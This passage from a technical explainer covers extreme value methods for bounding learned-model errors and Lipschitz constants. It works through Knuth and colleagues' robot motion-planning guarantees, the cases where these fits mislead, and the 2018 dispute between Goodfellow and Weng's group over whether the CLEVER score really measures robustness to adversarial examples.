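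The slope method fails under noise because two recordings that start from almost the same state can end a fixed distance apart, which makes the slope between them enormous. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, applied the method to three noisy systems, and the fitted shape ξ was positive each time (0.62, 0.33 and 0.16). A positive shape means the fitted distribution has no upper endpoint, so the estimated Lipschitz constant was infinite and the planner could find no plan.

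Their replacement fits errors directly, so it is much closer to the maximum-residual approach. They train one network to predict the motion and a second to predict a limit B(x, u) on the error at each state and input. For each transition in a separate dataset, they compute how much the error exceeds B in its worst component. They then take block maxima of this excess and estimate the endpoint φ of its distribution, so that errors stay within B + φ everywhere in the domain with a stated confidence. The method allows noise but assumes it is bounded, whereas the slope method allowed none.

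| System | Validation transitions | Estimated φ at 99% confidence | Runs | Worst tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadrotor, ten state variables | 100,000 | 0.0075 | 100 | 0.052 |
| Small real quadrotor | 10,800 | 0.0178 | 60 | 0.121 |
| Real wheeled robot | 3,300 | 0.0002 | 24 | 0.256 |

All 184 runs stayed within their tracking bounds. The 99 per cent applies to each estimated constant. The guarantee for a plan depends on five of these constants, so it holds at 95 per cent. For the small quadrotor, Knuth and colleagues thinned the transitions from each flight.

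The wheeled robot drove on cement with a patch of artificial rough ground, about 1.25 by 2.5 metres, that covered roughly 7 per cent of the test area. The team recorded about a third of the validation data with the patch in place, and the network learned a larger error limit there. The planner then found no plans across it. Without data from the patch, neither B nor φ would have accounted for it.

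Some recent work on related problems gives guarantees for a chosen share of cases instead of estimating the largest possible error. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) corrects a learned safety function with conformal prediction so that, with a chosen confidence, at most a chosen share of the states it labels safe are unsafe. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) similarly guarantees a chosen safety probability with a chosen confidence for linear systems, using sampled trajectories.

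### Where the fit misleads

The peaks-over-threshold method can give an upper confidence limit well below the largest possible error, as the machine with the wet patch shows. Its residuals lie evenly between 0 and 1, except for one in 10,000 that equals 3. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 residuals and sets the threshold u to 0.9. The sample has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no error of 3. In that case, roughly 100 residuals exceed the threshold, and their excesses have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.00083. The formulas give ξ = −1 and σ = 0.1, so the estimated endpoint is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Its standard error is about 0.007, and the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about 1.01.

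The true endpoint is 3. The fit test cannot detect the problem because the recorded excesses do follow the fitted distribution. Confidence limits account for sampling variation within the assumed family, but here the error comes from the assumption. Estimating slopes instead of error sizes would not help, since a pair of samples reveals the patch's steep edge only if one of them lands in the patch.

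In the remaining tenth of cases, the sample usually contains exactly one error of 3. The fitted shape parameter is then about 0.44, so the fitted distribution has no finite upper endpoint, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the fit. The engineer can see from this that something is wrong, but could also have seen it from the largest residual.

The theorem still holds, but it needs much longer blocks. Suppose that the patch produces errors spread evenly between 2 and 3. The block maxima then have a proper limit, a reverse Weibull distribution with its endpoint at 3, but it only emerges once nearly every block contains errors from the patch. With blocks of 100, about 99 in 100 contain none. Blocks of 100,000 would contain about ten such errors each, but recording 50 of those blocks would take nearly six days at ten steps a second.

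The fit can also fail in the opposite direction, giving a finite endpoint to noise that has none. Maxima of Gaussian noise approach the Gumbel family so slowly that at realistic block sizes a reverse Weibull distribution fits them better. For absolute errors in blocks of 1,000, the best fit has ξ of about −0.07 and an endpoint of about seven standard deviations, or 0.042 with the running example's standard deviation of 0.006. This endpoint is false, but it does little harm if the noise really is Gaussian, because errors that large would occur less than once in 100 billion steps.

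Even when the sample has found the right peak, the endpoint is hard to estimate in high dimensions. For a cone-shaped peak in d dimensions, the shape ξ is −1/d, which approaches zero as d grows, and an endpoint of u − σ/ξ goes to infinity as ξ reaches zero. The standard error of ξ under maximum likelihood is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. With 100 excesses in six dimensions, ξ is −0.17 with a standard error of 0.08, so the upper end of a 95 per cent interval is almost zero. With 100 excesses in twelve dimensions, the interval includes positive values of ξ, so the data are compatible with no finite endpoint.

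### The dispute over CLEVER

In 2018, image recognition researchers argued over the same kind of estimate. An *adversarial example* is an image with an alteration that a person hardly notices but that changes a network's answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates how large an alteration must be to change the answer. It starts from a sound inequality. If the network scores its answer above a rival by a margin g, and g changes at a rate of at most L near the image, then no alteration smaller than g/L can make the rival score higher.

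L is the largest size of the gradient of g within a ball around the image. Weng and colleagues sampled 500 blocks of 1,024 random points in the ball, kept the largest gradient size in each block, and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. They used the fitted location parameter as L, without adding a confidence margin. Bounded gradients can also lead to a Gumbel limit, which has no finite endpoint, so their argument that the limit must have one does not always hold.

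They also tested the family's fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which accepted it for nearly all images, and they took this as validation. They then ran attacks that search for small successful alterations. If an attack finds a successful alteration smaller than the score, the score is wrong as a lower limit. For the network Inception-v3 and alterations measured by ordinary distance, this happened on 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on which rival answer the attack aimed for. For the other two large networks it happened on at most 4 per cent. Weng and colleagues point out that these alterations were smaller than the score by fairly small amounts. Attacks can miss the smallest successful alteration, however, so the score may be wrong on more images than these percentages show.

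They also tried Wood and Zhang's slope method, which did much worse. For one network that reads handwritten digits, it estimated that an attack would have to alter an image by at least 0.98, but attacks succeeded with an average of 0.26 on the same scale. The images have 784 pixels, and in that many dimensions the slope between two random points is typically about a twenty-eighth of the steepest one. Knuth and colleagues' robots had far fewer dimensions, so this result does not show that their estimates are wrong, but it suggests checking slopes carefully for larger models.

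Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels before it reaches the network. Rounding hardly changes the image, so the network is as fragile as before. But the rounded value is constant except at the jumps between levels, so the gradient at random points is almost surely zero, and the CLEVER score wrongly indicates that the network is perfectly robust.

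A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so it does not meet the method's conditions. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep but continuous ramp. A finite sample is less likely to land on a ramp the narrower it is, so the method can fail with probability arbitrarily close to 1 even when all its conditions hold. He added that a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the sample missed the steep places.

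Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in October 2018, in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, that the score is for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore compute the gradient as though the rounding step were absent. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 images, masking the gradient with either coarse rounding of the colours or JPEG compression. Neither mask raised the average score. For the most likely wrong answer, it was 0.142 without a mask, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with compression. They concluded that their results resolved Goodfellow's concerns.

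The reply seems right for masks that the designer knows about. It doesn't answer his wider argument, because a designer cannot remove an unknown steep region from the calculation. An engineer with recordings of a machine has this problem, because nobody can look inside the machine to find its steep regions.

### What extrapolation is good for

The maximum residual gives no estimate of how much larger the error could be. Extreme value theory does, and the number of samples it needs stays manageable in many dimensions. In twelve dimensions, where the covering bound needed a trillion points, about 500 excesses over a high threshold are enough to show that the error distribution has a finite endpoint when the error has a cone-shaped peak, provided they all come from near the tip. The method relies on this condition instead of a trillion points, and no recorded data can confirm that it holds.

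The assumptions are at least explicit, and data can refute some of them. For example, Knuth and colleagues found positive shapes in 2022, which implied that the slopes had no upper limit. An engineer can also double the block size or raise the threshold and fit again. The estimated endpoint should stay roughly the same, and if it climbs steadily, the blocks are still too small.

The theory is on firmer ground when the engineer asks how often errors above some level occur, which does not require an endpoint. Suppose that in the running example 100 of the 1,000 residuals exceed 0.010, and that their excesses follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.002. The largest residual would then typically be about 0.02, as it is. The level that errors exceed once in 100,000 steps is

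0.010 + 0.002 × ln(0.1/0.00001) ≈ 0.028

Using 0.028 instead of 0.02 as the disturbance bound raises the upper end of the first reachable set from 1.01 to 1.018. The larger bound is an extrapolation to errors a hundred times rarer than 1,000 residuals can directly measure, so it is sensitive to the fitted shape parameter ξ. With 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, and changing ξ from zero to −0.1 or 0.1 would change the bound to 0.022 or 0.040.
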